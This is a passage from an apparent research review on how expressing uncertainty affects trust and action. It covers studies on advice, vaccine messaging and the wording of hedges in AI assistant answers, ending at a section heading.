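Research on advice gives more support to the fear that admitting doubt reduces trust. People often presume that someone who displays more confidence knows more, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) cites Price and Stone (2004) for this finding, along with research in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates.

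Trusting confident advisers more is a sensible heuristic when advisers who know more are usually more confident. It fails with an adviser who sounds equally confident about everything, as a fluent language model easily can.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguishes between an adviser who seems unsure and advice that is uncertain, which such research tends to combine. An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" seems unsure. "There is a 70% chance of rain" is uncertain advice, but an adviser can give it with complete assurance. Across 11 studies, 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event with the help of advice, then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

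Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

This tolerance had limits. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". INSEAD Knowledge reported that they also preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to ones near 50%. That preference is understandable, because a 50% chance of a home win is little help to someone who has to pick the winner. But a calibrated source must sometimes give figures near 50%, and the preference could lead a source designed to please its users to inflate them.

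The distinction may also explain why the verbal caveat did worse than the range in the experiments on official statistics. Unlike the range, the caveat did not show how large the error might be. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly suspect that the precision of numbers makes people less likely to see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

#### Following advice that comes with a range

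The 2023 paper measured whether people followed the advice, not only how they rated it. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people first made their own forecasts, mostly of scores in American sports, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They then saw a forecast from an adviser, which in ten of the studies was a statistical model. For example, one group might read that the model's best prediction was 45 total points, while another group also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's.

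In all but one of the studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations. People may not believe an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen, and someone whose own guess falls outside the interval may conclude that the guess was bad.

These results are evidence that stated uncertainty need not reduce reliance, whether the source is a person or a statistical model. They do not show calibrated reliance. The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, so the interval made people more willing to follow poor advice too. In the sports studies, people also could not have used the intervals to decide which forecasts to follow, because every game in a study had an interval of the same width, much like labeling every answer "79% sure".

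### When the source turns out to be wrong

People tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when feedback on accuracy is not easily available, according to Gaertig and Simmons, who cite experiments by Tenney and colleagues among others. The advantage lasts only while people don't notice the errors. A chatbot user who never checks the answers doesn't notice an error until she acts on it and, for example, misses a train.

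Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, tested how trust changes after an error is revealed. They showed 800 people a fictitious statement from a public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no uncertainty, another expressed uncertainty without giving a reason, a third attributed it to imprecision, and a fourth to incomplete patient data. Participants then learned that new data did show a link. Trust in the authority fell less among those who had been told of the uncertainty at the start, and giving a reason did not appear to harm trust.

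Batteux and colleagues found much the same with statements about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, trust in a government representative generally fell after people learned that the vaccine was less effective than stated, but it fell less if the first message had conveyed uncertainty.

Every participant in the experiment by Dries and colleagues saw the claim fail. Most answers from a good assistant are right, so the trust a caveat preserves after errors has to outweigh the trust it loses on all the answers that hold up. Suppose, for illustration, that stating uncertainty preserves half a standard deviation of trust each time a user discovers an error. A verbal caveat that lowers trust by 0.21 standard deviations, the pooled figure from van der Bles and colleagues, would then increase trust overall only if more than 42%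 of the answers that carried it turned out to be wrong.

In the running example, the assistant gets 21% of all its answers wrong, but 45% of those marked "55% sure". On these assumptions, a verbal caveat on every answer would lose the assistant more trust than it saved, while a caveat on only the doubtful answers would roughly break even. A range that lowered trust by 0.03 would be worthwhile if more than 6% of the answers were wrong. If users discovered only half of the errors, both break-even error rates would double, and the verbal caveat would lose more trust than it saved even on the doubtful answers.

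## When stated uncertainty makes people less willing to act

A parent may respect a health agency for admitting that it doesn't know how well a new vaccine works, and still delay her child's vaccination because of that admission. The evidence on trust therefore doesn't show whether stated uncertainty discourages action.

Doubt can also make people rely less on a claim while making them more likely to act against a danger. If an assistant writes "The fever is probably harmless, but I'm not sure", a parent who takes the doubt seriously will rely less on the answer and is more likely to call a doctor. If it writes "The fever probably needs a doctor tonight, but I'm not sure", she may stay home because of the same doubt. Most experiments on this question come from public health, where messages usually recommend action. In those experiments, people who doubt the message tend to do less.

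### Ellsberg's urns

The main psychological reason to expect inaction is ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose probabilities are unknown. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn has 50 of each colour, but the player doesn't know the mix in the second. She picks a colour and an urn, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it has her colour.

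Many people prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on. No belief about the unknown urn can justify this. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 50%, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. The player could also remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose her colour. If the share of red balls in the unknown urn is r, her chance of winning is then ½ × r + ½ × (1 − r), which is 50% whatever r is.

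Han (2021), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reviews several explanations for why uncertainty makes people less willing to act. One is that missing information makes people feel less competent to decide, and another is that they compare themselves with someone who knows more. The economists Chow and Sarin found support for the second explanation, because people were less reluctant to bet when they learned that nobody could know the odds. If so, "I couldn't find this year's timetable" should put a traveller off more than "Nobody knows yet whether the drivers will strike", because someone else has the timetable.

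### How a caveat could lead to inaction

A caveat can make an option resemble the urn whose mix is unknown. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of catching a disease this winter and would lose ten days if she caught it. A vaccine would halve that chance, but she would lose 0.4 days to getting it and to its side effects. On average she loses 1 day without the vaccine and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 days with it, so she should get it.

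Suppose that experts admit uncertainty but don't change their best estimates. If she goes by those estimates, her decision stays the same. But in one mathematical model of ambiguity aversion, a person judges each option by the worst probability in the range. The table shows the days she would expect to lose under that rule.

| What the experts tell her | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
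| 10% chance of illness, vaccine prevents half of cases | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5% to 15% chance of illness, vaccine prevents half of cases | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 10% chance of illness, vaccine prevents 20% to 80% of cases | 1.0 | 1.2 |

For someone averse to ambiguity, doubt about how dangerous an illness is strengthens the reason to get vaccinated, because the vaccine prevents more illness in a bad winter. Doubt about how well the vaccine works reverses the decision, because it makes vaccination look worse without changing the expected loss from going unvaccinated. Ambiguity aversion therefore leads people away from whichever option the doubt makes look worse, which is sometimes inaction.

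The theory also suggests that the form of a confidence indicator matters. "I'm not sure" should put off an ambiguity-averse reader more than "70% sure", which gives her a known probability if she believes the figure.

### Experiments in which doubt lowered vaccination intentions

Han, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Communication of Scientific Uncertainty about a Novel Pandemic Health Threat*, gave 2,701 adults in Spain a made-up newspaper article about a pandemic disease and a vaccine against it. One version expressed no uncertainty, another expressed uncertainty about both the disease's risk and the vaccine's effectiveness, and a third expressed the same uncertainty but stressed that it was to be expected. Readers of both uncertain versions were less willing to get vaccinated than readers of the first, and stressing that uncertainty was to be expected didn't make them more willing.

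The effect seems to have been small. In *Prior Vaccination and Effectiveness of Communication Strategies Used to Describe Infectious Diseases*, Valley, Scherer and colleagues analysed answers from 16,401 people in 11 countries in the same project. They compared confident language with uncertain language that presented the uncertainty as normal. Confident language raised the odds of a higher vaccination intention by a factor of 1.2 among people who had not had a recent flu vaccination, and by 1.3 among those who had. If half the readers of the uncertain version reached a given point on the intention scale, about 55% of readers of the confident version would reach it with a factor of 1.2, and about 57% with a factor of 1.3. By comparison, a recent flu vaccination raised the odds by a factor of 5.8.

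The articles also differed in how severe they made the outbreak sound. Health officials in the confident version were "confident that this outbreak will be a bad one", while those in the uncertain version said it was too soon to tell how bad it would be. Someone who expects a bad outbreak has more reason to get vaccinated than someone who has read that it may turn out mild. Part of the drop could therefore be a sensible response to a smaller expected danger rather than aversion to ambiguity. The results from Spain fit this explanation, because Han and colleagues found that the uncertain articles affected intentions partly by changing how likely and how severe readers thought the disease was.

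#### The US message on vaccines and autism

On November 19, 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had stated the scientific consensus that there is no link, but the new version emphasised that studies had not ruled one out. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, April 2026), the psychologist Robert Böhm and his colleagues tested the effect of this change. They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, who read the old statement, the new statement or neither.

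People who read the CDC's new statement thought side effects more likely, worried more about vaccine safety, trusted the CDC less and were less willing to get vaccinated, according to BNITM's *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*. The consensus statement increased people's intention to get vaccinated, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026). The new statement had a similar effect on people regardless of their politics.

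This is good evidence that an official expression of doubt can discourage action. But the new statement also included a claim, quoted in CIDRAP's *Words matter*, that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. That accusation could lower trust and vaccination intentions even without any statement about what scientists know.

The doubt was also out of proportion to the evidence, as one of the researchers pointed out in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). No number of studies can rule out a link too weak to detect, so "not ruled out" applies to almost any suspected harm and gives the reader no idea how likely that harm is. An assistant that adds "but I could be wrong" to a well-established fact makes the same mistake. Misleading doubt therefore caused the loss of action in this experiment, and the University of Copenhagen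 stresses that the study is not an argument against openness about real uncertainty.

### Experiments in which intentions held up

A fair test of stated uncertainty keeps the best estimate the same and adds only the uncertainty. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns ran such a test in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, with 2,165 British adults on December 22, 2020, early in the country's COVID-19 vaccination campaign. Participants imagined being offered a new vaccine and read an estimate of either its effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects. Some saw only the estimate, others also saw a range, and a third group saw the estimate and range with an explanation of why nobody could be more exact.

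Neither version of the range lowered people's willingness to get vaccinated. The only measurable negative effect was on perceived safety, which was 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale among people who saw the safety range with an explanation. That explanation mentioned that side effects might appear after the trials had ended, which gave readers another reason for concern.

The participants then read an update in which the vaccine had performed at the worst end of the original range. The rate of serious side effects, for example, had risen from 2 to 6 in 10,000. People who had originally seen a range for effectiveness were now more willing to get vaccinated than those who had seen only the estimate. The difference for safety was in the same direction but not quite significant, perhaps because both side effect rates seemed tiny. Leaving out the range to protect vaccination rates may therefore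 make people less willing to get vaccinated later, if the estimate proves too optimistic.

The study's participants were unusually willing to get vaccinated, and the researchers measured intentions, not vaccinations. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 300 people. A study that size would very likely detect a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation but would usually miss a drop of a tenth.

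Stedtnitz and colleagues also suggest why similar experiments disagree. A study by Kelp and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered vaccine acceptance. However, its confident text claimed "100% effective" protection against severe cases, while its uncertain text gave no numbers and used words such as "most". Readers could have been reacting to vagueness or to a less impressive vaccine. Those explanations fit less well with a study by Morton and colleagues, which found people less willing to take environmental action when the probability of extreme weather was given as a range instead of a single figure. Other experiments, on topics such as climate change, genetically modified food and COVID-19 deaths, found that uncertainty had no effect on what people intended to do or which measures they supported.

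#### More worry but no less action

Han's 2021 experiment used a real disease, COVID-19, instead of a hypothetical one. In May and June 2020, 1,497 American adults read about the pandemic. The control text expressed no scientific uncertainty, and the other versions added uncertainty about how severe the pandemic was, how it would develop and whether anyone could control it.

The uncertainty made people more worried and made them think they were more likely to catch the disease. It did not reduce their intentions to wash their hands, wear masks or avoid gatherings. Their intention to get vaccinated was slightly higher than in the control group, by 0.17 standard deviations, although a test across all five groups found no significant difference. Han suggests that the doubts may have had opposing effects, making people sceptical about whether precautions worked but also more afraid of going without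 them. Official rules that made some precautions compulsory may also have hidden an effect.

One group read that uncertainty was normal and that nobody could know the answers. Their worry did not differ significantly from that of the control group, or from that of people who read about the uncertainty without this reassurance. Han took the first result as a sign that the wording helped, but the second result and the failure of similar wording in Spain leave only weak support for telling people to expect uncertainty.

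#### When a forecast of no danger is uncertain

In the vaccine studies, the message without stated uncertainty favoured action, so adding uncertainty could only weaken the case for acting. A weather forecast can favour either acting or doing nothing. In experiments by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salting the roads. Stedtnitz and colleagues report that participants who were shown the forecast's uncertainty took precautions more often when these were appropriate and less often when they were unnecessary.

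Both changes make sense under the cost-loss model. A manager who sees only a forecast overnight low of 1°C and takes it literally doesn't salt the roads, but a 20% chance of frost makes salting worthwhile if it costs less than 20% of the loss from an icy night. A forecast low of −1°C alone would lead her to salt, but if the chance of frost is 60% and salting costs 70% of the loss, it isn't worthwhile.

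An AI answer can reassure people in the same way as a forecast of 1°C. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and the assistant replies "yes", an accurate 80% confidence figure alongside the answer should lead her to ask a pharmacist. Her doubt then reduces her reliance on the answer and increases her precautions.

### Labels for the quality of the evidence

These studies mostly stated uncertainty about the facts themselves. Schneider and colleagues instead studied indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind a claim. They ran three experiments with 6,489 people in Britain between April and July 2020. Everyone read an estimate of how many people would die out of every 100 who tested positive for COVID-19 (8 in April). The control group read only this estimate, while other groups also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence.

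Participants rated how accurate, reliable and trustworthy they found the figure. They also rated how likely they were to base their own decisions on it and how far the government should do so. The researchers averaged these last two ratings into a score for intended use. The table shows how each label changed the ratings compared with no label, in standard deviations. The April labels called the quality of the evidence "uncertain" and the July labels called it "low", but a check found no significant difference between the two wordings.

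| Label | Month | Trust in the figure | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, because experts disagree | April | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain, because data are lacking | April | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| Could be high or low | May | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| Fairly certain, because experts agree | May | +0.24 | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| Fairly certain, because there are ample data | May | +0.13 (n.s.) | 0 (n.s.) |
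| Low, no reason given | July | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Low, because experts disagree | July | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.16 (n.s.) |
| Low, because data are lacking | July | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) |
| Could be high or low | July | −0.22 (n.s.) | −0.29 |
| High, no reason given | July | +0.16 (n.s.) | 0 (n.s.) |
| High, because experts agree | July | +0.18 (n.s.) | +0.03 (n.s.) |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

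Labels that described the evidence as low quality reduced intended use, but labels that described it as high quality never increased intended use. The high-quality labels may have raised trust a little, since all four estimates are positive, but only one was significant. The difference between the labels is probably because people assume an official figure rests on good evidence unless they read otherwise, so only a label that contradicts this assumption gives them much reason to change their minds.

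Adding a reason to a low label may be useful to readers, but the July results don't show that it preserves their willingness to use the figure. Neither of the two low labels with reasons differed significantly from no label, but the groups in July were less than half as large as those in April, so the experiment was less able to detect effects of the same size. The low labels with and without reasons also did not differ significantly from each other.

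The label "could be high or could be low" is the closest match to Ellsberg's unknown urn. Taken literally, it gives readers no information, since the quality of any evidence could be high or low, but it reduced intended use about as much as "low" did. In July, the ambiguous label had an effect of −0.29, compared with an average of −0.14 for the plain "high" and "low" labels. That gap fits ambiguity aversion, but the researchers didn't test it. Readers may also have reasoned that nobody would mention the quality of the evidence unless something was wrong with it. An assistant that writes "I couldn't assess these sources" could get the same reaction as one that calls its sources poor.

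Participants' answers were consistent with statistical models in which labels made the figure seem less certain and therefore less trustworthy, which reduced intended use. The experiments changed only the labels, so they can't establish that lower trust caused the lower intended use.

Using a fatality rate less in decisions also doesn't mean taking fewer precautions, because someone who doubts that 8% of patients die may fear that the true figure is higher. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, that came closer to measuring action. The researchers told people that eye protection worked against COVID-19 and labelled the quality of the evidence. A low-quality label made eye protection seem less effective, but it lowered people's intention to wear it in only one of two studies.

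#### Why accurate labels can lower average reliance

If low-certainty labels reduce use and high-certainty labels don't increase it, then labeling a mixed set of claims will lower average use, even if every label is accurate. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, 60 with strong evidence and 40 with weak evidence. Without labels, a user rates her willingness to use each claim at 5 out of 7. With labels, her rating stays at 5 for the well-supported claims and drops to 4 for the others, a larger drop than the experiments found. Her average falls to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. To keep the average at 5, she would have to rate the well-supported claims at about 5.7.

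Whether the fall is a mistake depends on how willing she should have been to use each kind of claim. The table shows three possibilities, with invented ratings.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her ratings without labels | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Her ratings with labels | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Ideal ratings if she had assumed that all the evidence was strong | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ideal ratings if she had been right on average | 6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
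| Ideal ratings if the weak evidence is nearly as good | 5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

If she had assumed all the evidence was strong, the labels corrected that error, and her average rating should have fallen further. If she had been right on average, the labels made her too reluctant to use the strong claims but brought her rating of the weak claims much closer to the ideal. Her average error, in either direction, fell from 1.2 points to 0.8. The labels did harm only if the weak evidence was nearly as good as the strong. In that case, she overreacted to the word "weak", and her rating of those claims was 0.8 points from the ideal instead of 0.2.

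In all three cases, the whole reduction falls on the weakly supported claims, so it is a selective cut and not depressed reliance.

The asymmetry may also be weaker with a chatbot. Schneider and colleagues showed each participant one figure with at most one label. Someone who sees dozens of labelled answers may learn that "high" is informative because other answers are marked "low", or may learn to ignore both labels.

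### What makes inaction more likely

How people respond to uncertainty depends partly on what happens if they do nothing. In interviews for *Public preferences for vaccination and antiviral medicines*, people considered two flu pandemic scenarios. When the danger was uncertain, the most common response was to "wait and see" or do nothing yet. When it was clearly severe, almost all said they would follow official advice. The scenarios differed in severity as well as certainty, but the interviews show how waiting can seem safe. People who wait can still get vaccinated later, but they may catch the disease first.

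Accepting a chatbot's answer is often easier than checking it, so users may accept an answer even when they have some doubt about it. In the vaccine studies, waiting was the easier choice, and doubt gave people another reason to wait. Those results may therefore overstate how readily a hedge would make someone reject an AI answer. They apply more directly when the answer recommends something that takes effort, such as seeing a doctor or replacing a faulty boiler.

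The effect also depends on whether the doubt is about the danger or the remedy. The worked example predicts that ambiguity-averse people will take more precautions when the danger is uncertain and avoid a remedy when its effectiveness is uncertain. The two experiments led by Han fit this prediction loosely. Vaccination intentions fell in the Spanish experiment, where the article raised doubts about the vaccine as well as the disease. They did not fall in the American experiment, where the doubt was mostly about the pandemic. But the two experiments differed in many other ways.

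Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Communicating Uncertainty About COVID-19 in the News*, varied the two kinds of uncertainty separately. They gave 371 Chinese adults articles about people who carried the virus without symptoms. Uncertainty about how infectious these carriers were made readers more inclined to look for further information, with an average rating of 5.60 against 5.31 on a seven-point scale. Uncertainty about how to control the spread made the problem seem more serious, at 5.39 against 5.10. The study found no sign that uncertainty about control discouraged precautions. If anything, it was indirectly linked to stronger intentions to take them, through readers seeing the problem as more serious and seeking more information. The researchers estimated that their sample was small enough to leave only about a 60% chance of detecting effects of this size.

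In *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021) had German students read short texts about electromagnetic fields. The students found a text more alarming when it said that nobody could be sure the legal limits on mobile phone radiation were strict enough, but their trust in those limits didn't change. The researchers didn't measure what the students would do. Fear might lead some people to use their phones less and others to stop reading about the radiation.

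Uncertainty stated in numbers seems less likely to discourage action than uncertainty stated in words. The ranges in the British vaccine experiment left intentions unchanged, while the experiments in which intentions fell mostly used verbal doubt. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that a range reassures people because it implies that the experts have the uncertainty under control. A range also gives worried readers a limit to how bad things could be. The comparison is indirect because the experiments also differed in topic and in the other content of their messages. Ranges can discourage action too, as in Morton's result on extreme weather.

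A range may also leave intentions unchanged because readers don't use it. Wiedemann and colleagues told some students that power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia worldwide, and told others that the number was between 100 and 2,400. The two groups rated the risk similarly, although the lower end of the range would make the problem 24 times smaller. The road-salting experiments are stronger evidence for stating uncertainty in numbers, because participants who were given uncertainty information made better decisions.

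Finally, a message can state doubt and still give definite advice. According to BNITM, Böhm urged health authorities to accompany any statement of uncertainty with the state of the research and "a clear recommendation for action". This is sensible, because people who don't know what to do about a doubt may do nothing. An assistant could write "I'm only 90% sure that this mushroom is edible, so don't eat it." The user then doesn't have to work out that 90% is far too low for a mushroom.

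None of the vaccine experiments compared the same uncertain message with and without a recommendation, so they don't show how much a recommendation would help. The 11-country project suggests that one may not be enough. Its sample article ended with an expert urging people to get vaccinated even if they had questions about their risk or the vaccine. Valley and colleagues don't list that advice among the parts that varied, so readers of the uncertain versions probably saw it too, and they were still slightly less willing to get vaccinated.

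## Doubt expressed in the wording of an AI answer

Readers who doubt a vaccine article can get vaccinated or wait, while a chatbot user who doubts an answer can usually check it. A hedge might therefore lead her to a better source, not just discourage her from using the answer. That only helps if hedges appear mainly in wrong answers.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an early experiment on hedges with 404 Americans. Participants could use any sources to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers, four right and four wrong, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. One of the three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half the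 answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like").

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
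|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

(The first figure for the group with no AI is how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.)

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker, non-significant effects in the same directions. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better. They differed clearly only in how much people wanted to use the system afterwards.

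The reasons people gave for the hedges may explain that difference. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where people more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. Similarly, Gaertig and Simmons had found that people rated human advisers lower for seeming unsure but not for giving uncertain advice.

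#### Agreement with right and wrong answers

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often people in the two hedged groups agreed with the AI's correct and incorrect answers, along with the sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) calculated from those rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
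|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge on the answer | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedge on the answer | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge on the answer | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedge on the answer | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Both hedges made people more cautious, but neither made them noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect from hedges placed at random. People could still have improved by checking the hedged answers. Those in the first-person group did report searching the internet more often for hedged answers (34% against 23%), but the extra searching seems to have had little effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

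Caution improved accuracy because half of the AI's answers were wrong. A first-person hedge reduced agreement with right answers by 3.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8.4 points. If people reacted the same way to a better assistant, the hedge would raise their accuracy only if the assistant was right less than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 57%. Current assistants exceed both rates on many everyday questions, and adding hedges at random to those answers would make users less accurate.

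The hedges also seem to have affected how people treated answers without them. In the first-person group, participants' final answers were right 75.7% of the time when the AI hedged and 73.6% when it didn't, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. The comparison is rough because these estimates come from different statistical models, but most of the gain apparently came from people being warier of all the answers. Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. This is correct when comparing hedged and unhedged answers within a group, but the group that saw first-person hedges was more accurate than the group that saw none.

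Hedges also made people less sure of their own final answers, although those answers were no less accurate. In a later experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for the AI's answer as a whole also lowered users' confidence in themselves.

### How well models' own hedges mark errors

Models' unprompted hedges signal errors somewhat better than chance. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so about three-quarters of the errors came without a warning. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. The wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

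For a user who needs two minutes to check an answer, those hedges would matter only if an error wasted about three to five minutes of her time. The models got more than 40% of the questions wrong, so the range would be different for easier questions.

Hedges also did not reliably indicate when a question lacked necessary information, such as one asking when the last train leaves without naming the station. Answering these questions required guessing what the user meant, and 52% of the answers were wrong. But wrong answers to these questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete questions (27% against 22%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

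Even when a model's wording carries information, readers may not be able to use it. Duan, Liu and colleagues found in *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* that a model's uncertainty phrases give useful signals about its confidence, but that models use these phrases differently from people.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A developer could instead measure the model's confidence and word the answers to match. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how much this might help. In the study, 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each was right. The questions came from academic multiple-choice tests and a trivia collection, and most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers for themselves.

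Some participants saw the models' default explanations. Others saw explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants responded strongly to these phrases, and their estimates rose with each increase in stated confidence.

The table compares the models' internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, with readers' estimates. Lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better.

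| | Model's internal confidence | Readers of default wording | Readers of matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' own probabilities distinguished them fairly well. Wording that matched those probabilities closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between readers and models.

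Readers of default explanations also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. In its announcement of the study, UC Irvine (2025) presented this as a general tendency to overestimate language models. Part of the overestimate may come from the researchers' decision to sample questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which brought in many more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of the larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the selected questions. A reader who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have been about right for the model in general but too high for the experiment. The selection doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were right.

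#### Longer explanations

Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with only the phrase. The long explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On AUROC, a measure of this ability where 0.5 is chance, readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase across the three models, and the data favoured no real difference.

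An assistant that writes "I'm not sure" and then four fluent paragraphs may weaken the hedge, because a long answer reassures readers whether or not it is accurate.

#### What the matching left out

Participants in the study saw a balanced mixture of the three levels of doubt, whatever the model's confidence was, so nobody used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers simulated such an assistant afterwards by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match up to a confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

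The researchers chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, a smaller improvement over the default wording. People who used a matched assistant for weeks might do better than the simulation, because they could learn that its hedges were informative.

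The prompts also changed the content of the explanations beyond the opening phrase. To get doubtful explanations, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure, and its output sometimes included arguments against its own answer. In one example, a short explanation began with doubt about answer A and ended with D as the correct answer. Readers of such an explanation had information besides the hedge with which to judge the answer.

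Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could search the internet, and many did.

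### A moderate hedge on every answer

In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee tested three levels of expressed uncertainty with 156 people who played Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner works out which of the words on the table it refers to. The researchers simulated help from a language model and varied how much uncertainty it expressed with phrases like "I'm sure that" and "It could be".

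Players trusted the AI most, were most satisfied and performed best when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty, whether the AI in their game was more or less accurate. This complicates the case for calibrated wording, in which an AI that is nearly always right sounds more certain than one that is often wrong.

The trust and satisfaction results are easier to explain than the performance result. People may simply find moderate doubt the most agreeable, in which case we can learn little about reliance from those results. For performance, moderate doubt may have kept players from accepting suggestions without thought, while strong doubt may have led them to ignore good ones. This explanation would fit a game like Codenames, in which every clue is open to interpretation and players can judge a suggestion for themselves. It may not apply when someone asks for a train time or a drug dose,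 because they can't judge the answer by looking at it.

The study also showed different levels of doubt to different people, so it tested how doubtful an AI should sound overall, not whether its wording should vary from one answer to the next. A calibrated assistant could sound moderately doubtful on average and still hedge its wrong answers much more than its right ones. If the 156 participants were split equally, about 52 saw each level of doubt, and each combination of doubt and accuracy had fewer. The study could therefore have missed a modest shift in the best level of doubt as accuracy changed.

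Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty, and advise developers to put accuracy first when the task is hard or the AI is weak. This does not mean every answer should start with "I think", because a phrase used in every answer can't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

### Hedges on the wrong answers and on the right ones

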